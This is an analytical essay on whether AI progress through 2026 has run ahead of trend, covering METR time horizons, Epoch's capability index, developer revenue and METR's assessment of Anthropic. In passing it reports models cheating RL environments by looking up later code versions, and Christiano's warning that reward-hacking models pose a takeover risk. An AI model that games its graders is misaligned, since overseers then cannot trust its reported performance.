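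If the computing used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a tenfold gain equals 1.7 years of growth. The full o1 came about seven months after GPT-4o, so by this measure it was about thirteen months ahead of trend. But developers also improve their methods, and Ryan Greenblatt, who counts both methods and computing, estimates that a fourfold gain equals only about half a year of progress. On that basis, the tenfold gain equals ten months, and o1 was only three months ahead. Even a hundredfold gain, measured against computing alone, would put o1 less than three years ahead, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

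The gain was also uneven. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI looked at showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning models were hardly better than others at creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reported that people didn't prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some language tasks. There was a jump in mathematics, where GPT-4o got fewer than two of the 15 AIME questions right and o1 got eleven. Across everything people use AI for, the gain was more like a year of somewhat faster progress.

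It is less clear how much of the gain came from training. Ord attributes most of the gain to longer answers, while Epoch AI splits it about evenly between training and longer thinking, though they used some of the same data on Claude. They may disagree partly because they classify the gain from longer answers differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and Epoch AI's method counts the benefit of this extra length as a gain from training.

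### Were better training environments already priced in?

By mid-2025 some people expected a second, larger jump in progress. In reinforcement learning, models practise in environments, which are simulated settings, such as a copy of a website or a folder of program code, with tasks and an automatic grader. Many of the early environments were poor. These people reasoned that once developers bought good ones, reinforcement learning would work much better and progress would rise well above trend.

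In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), Greenblatt agreed that RL environments would improve and would drive a good part of progress. But he thought the existing trend already reflected such improvements, because better environments had probably driven much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025 as well. A steady trend in AI comes from many hard-won advances, several of which look to insiders big enough to break the trend. Without them, progress would have slowed. By his estimate, an advance that doubles efficiency sustains the trend for only three months. He added that a lack of promising ideas would be a reason to expect a slowdown.

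Greenblatt then considered four replies. The first was that companies had only just begun to work on environments, so the trend couldn't reflect their effect yet. He answered that the people and money for this work would come from other projects that were probably almost as useful, and that companies had always shifted effort like this. He granted that progress would jump if environments turned out to be a far better use of resources than anything else, but he saw little public evidence for that.

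Another reply was that AI would soon cross a threshold and build its own environments. Greenblatt expected AI to help people build mediocre environments long before it could build good ones alone, so the effect should grow gradually. He guessed that models were about three years from doing most of the work themselves.

Some people thought companies were badly mismanaging their largest training runs and would soon stop. One critic of this view thought companies would always mismanage them to some extent, because they keep moving to larger clusters of chips before mastering the old ones. Fixing the mistakes could hardly yield more than a fourfold gain, since a company could train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved its problems. This slack might last until computing power stops growing, and then be exploited over a short period.

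The last reply concerned OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which reportedly depended on a new way of checking answers. Greenblatt thought the advance was real but would add less than three months' worth of progress in software engineering. Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without the new method.

"Priced in" is only a metaphor here, since nobody trades a trend in AI progress. This leaves a gap in the argument, because nothing forces the next advance to be the same size as the last. A firm short of skilled people may leave a very good idea unused for a long time, as several did with reasoning. The argument depends on luck averaging out over many advances, so a single large enough advance would make it fail.

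Greenblatt counts perhaps two massive breaks in trend in about twenty years: the training of large neural networks, beginning with AlexNet, and, less certainly, the scaling of pre-training, beginning with GPT-1. He thinks reasoning models probably made progress somewhat faster than trend in 2025 but doesn't count them as a third break. Both earlier breaks used existing hardware slack. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards made for video games, and the later GPT models used thousands of chips that companies could already buy.

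Two cases are too few to estimate the rate of breaks reliably, and Greenblatt would accept anything from one every seven years to one every twenty. If breaks come at random, the chance of at least one in the next three years is between 14% and 35%, or 26% at his central rate of one every ten years, which is considerably higher than the phrase "priced in" suggests.

### A billion dollars' worth of practice

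Greenblatt also estimated what developers could afford to spend on environments. He expected OpenAI to spend perhaps $30 billion in total in 2025 and Anthropic perhaps $6 billion. A twentieth of such budgets could easily come to $1 billion, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each. He thought a company could reasonably spend about as much on making an environment as on the computing to train with it, and he put that computing cost at $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task.

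That same month The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain heard from 18 people at laboratories and start-ups that single tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of the office program Slack may cost $300,000. They cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task, so a cheap, badly made task can waste more money on computing than it saves.

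Sellers told Barber and Denain that the hardest part is making more tasks without lowering their quality. They have to manage large numbers of contractors, check that the tasks can be solved, and stop models from cheating, for example by looking up later versions of the code they are supposed to repair. A company can't do all this in a few weeks, however large its budget, so this slack is hard to exploit suddenly. It is also hard to keep private, because sellers charge four to five times as much for an environment that only one customer may use, which gives laboratories a reason to share.

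### Greenblatt's forecast a year later

Greenblatt's clearest forecast is for September 2028. Extending the existing trend, he predicted that models would then be able to complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. In late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The length of these tasks would have to double about every five months to grow from one working day to a month by then.

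Greenblatt's broader expectation of fairly steady progress has been less accurate. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Greenblatt had said progress might accelerate in this way, but it wasn't his default expectation.

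Greenblatt's narrower claim about environments is harder to judge. Building environments is part of AI research, so some of the help METR describes may have been with building them. Greenblatt didn't expect that help to show up much in overall progress, and nobody has published figures that separate it from other help.

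## Has AI progress stayed on trend through 2026?

METR's finding about faster progress covers one company and one kind of task. Three running measures give a broader view: the length of the tasks AI can complete, Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, and the leading developers' revenue. All three have grown faster since 2024 than before, and none shows anything close to a ten-year jump. But the task-length measure has become so imprecise that a jump of several months could go unnoticed in it.

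### Time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and pays specialists to attempt most of them. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has the form

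p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length of task that the model completes half the time. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's first update for 2026, estimates the recent rate at about tenfold a year, a steeper slope than before. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' compute, for much the same reason Ord gave.

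In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 led at the time, with about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and scored about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That gain would have taken nearly nine months at the old rate, so Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of the old trend, but only two months ahead of the tenfold one.

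But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if time horizons grew tenfold a year, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take thirteen months. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to guess how long a person would take. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

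METR published a new version on 20 November, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

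In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the usual charts greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap needn't contradict the trend, because if horizons grow tenfold a year, a 33-fold gap is a delay of only about eighteen months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the estimates between June and October, which would be a more serious problem for the trend if it continued.

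### Epoch AI's index

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that a model of ability C will score about

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores, and can then compare two models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

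In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models probably explain much of this, although the best-fitting date for the speedup is five months before o1's release. Because such a result can depend on which models are counted, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* repeats the test on four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main numbered releases of three companies.

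Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on the index in late 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave both models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short at ordinary professional work, which matters here because the argument about slack is mainly about usefulness.

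### Revenue

Revenue tracks usefulness more closely. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. The apparent acceleration may reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total. Todd points out that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's has grown three- to fourfold.

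Total revenue growth can accelerate in this way even if no company's growth does. Suppose one company has 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

The 2026 rate is also the least certain, because it comes from only a few months of data. Eightfold annual growth is equivalent to revenue rising 68% in one quarter, and a handful of large contracts could change that figure considerably. Revenue can understate usefulness when competition from free models keeps prices low.

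### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR had much better data for its assessment of Anthropic than outsiders normally get. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models for the work.

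On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal (*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). To estimate the speedup, an analyst fits one straight line to each period's scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

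For Anthropic's models the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks.

On AI Impacts' measure, a year at 1.9 times the old speed puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of trend, with a confidence interval of six months to nearly two years. The old speed was already fast, because the period used to measure it began in March 2024, just before the index's earlier acceleration.

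METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this very uncertain. Other causes probably contributed in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

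The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

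Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR got 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July carried little risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that the company had already crossed that threshold.

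Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old speed. He thinks the internal scores of unreleased models rule that out. After a single jump, Anthropic would stay 0.9 years ahead of the old trend. If it instead keeps progressing at 1.9 times the old speed, it will be 1.8 years ahead by October 2027.

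### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Models improve through better methods and more computing. If the two used to contribute equally and computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement.

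Researchers also need computing for experiments. Suppose progress in methods is proportional to

√(labour × experiment computing)

Tripling progress with the same computing power would take nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

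Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive should also give them more computing. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing, but experiments use a lot of computing too. Tadepalli takes progress as proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

With this formula, tripling progress takes 7.4 times as much labour if computing for experiments stays the same, but only three times as much if that computing also triples. Tadepalli concludes that less than half of the acceleration is due to AI itself.

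If that is right, Anthropic did roughly what the efficient-market argument predicts, moving more chips into research as AI made each chip more valuable there. Cotra's account is more worrying, because better AI could keep speeding up research even if the chip supply did not grow any faster. The redacted evidence might show which account is closer to the truth.

### Which predictions can be scored?

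The table compares what Christiano and Yudkowsky expected in 2018 and 2021 with the position in December 2026.

| Prediction | Who made it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI will earn money before very powerful AI exists | Christiano | Correct |
| Investors will put large sums into AI before then | Christiano | Correct |
| World output will double in four years before it doubles in one | Christiano | Too early to tell |
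| The economy will look almost normal until AI is very powerful | Yudkowsky | Holds for total output so far |
| A sudden break will follow | Yudkowsky | Too early to tell |

The first two results are the best evidence for Christiano. Companies sell imperfect AI for billions of dollars, and capital spending at four of them will exceed $700 billion this year. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that such systems could earn much in a heavily regulated economy. But Christiano predicted the shape of AI progress better than its speed. For example, his forecast for Codex's income was too low.

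Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on one numerical forecast. After the 2021 debate, Christiano gave about an 8% chance that AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which both had thought unlikely. Somebody who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is a small update.

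World output is still growing at about 3% a year. Both men can accept that figure, since Christiano never said when the four-year doubling would begin. Even if growth accelerates without a jump, his forecast will depend on how quickly it does so. If the growth rate doubled every year, output would grow by 6%, 12%, 24% and 48%, doubling over those four years before it doubled in a single year. If the growth rate rose tenfold every year, to 30% and then 300%, the one-year doubling would come first.

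### Does Christiano's warning contradict his argument?

Forbes Australia reported that Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat the grading.

This doesn't contradict the claim that slack gets used early. Abilities can grow smoothly until AI is able to take over, and people can see the danger approaching and still fail to stop it. Christiano also never ruled out a sudden takeoff, and in 2021 he still gave it about a one-in-three chance.

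The warning fits less well with his forecast about output. If output grew 3% in the past year, it would have to grow about 25% a year from now on to complete a four-year doubling by November 2029. A takeover within three years would therefore almost certainly come before such a doubling. That wouldn't strictly refute the forecast, which only compares two doublings, but people would lose much of the advance notice that an economic boom was supposed to give them. Christiano may expect AI to become dangerous sooner, relative to its effect on the economy, than he did in 2018.

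### Why a fast trend can look like a jump

An office manager might test the best AI model every January on a job that takes a person eight hours. If the model's time horizon is two hours one year, METR's curve with b = 1 gives it a 20% chance of success. If the horizon is 20 hours a year later, the chance is 71%. The manager would probably think that AI had suddenly learned the job, but couldn't tell from two tests whether the horizon grew a little every month or rose tenfold in one day.

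In the same way, mathematicians who had last looked at AI in 2025 probably saw a bigger leap in the October 2026 release than those who had followed the results since February did.

More frequent checks help only if they are precise. If the horizon grows tenfold a year, it grows 21% a month, which is much smaller than the error in METR's figure for Opus 4.6. Outsiders also have to wait for companies to release models, so even someone who checks every week sees progress in steps.

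The difference may not matter much to anyone whose preparation for AI takes longer than a year. If a legislature needs eighteen months to pass a law, time horizons would grow about thirtyfold between the first draft and the final vote, even if every monthly increase were the same size.
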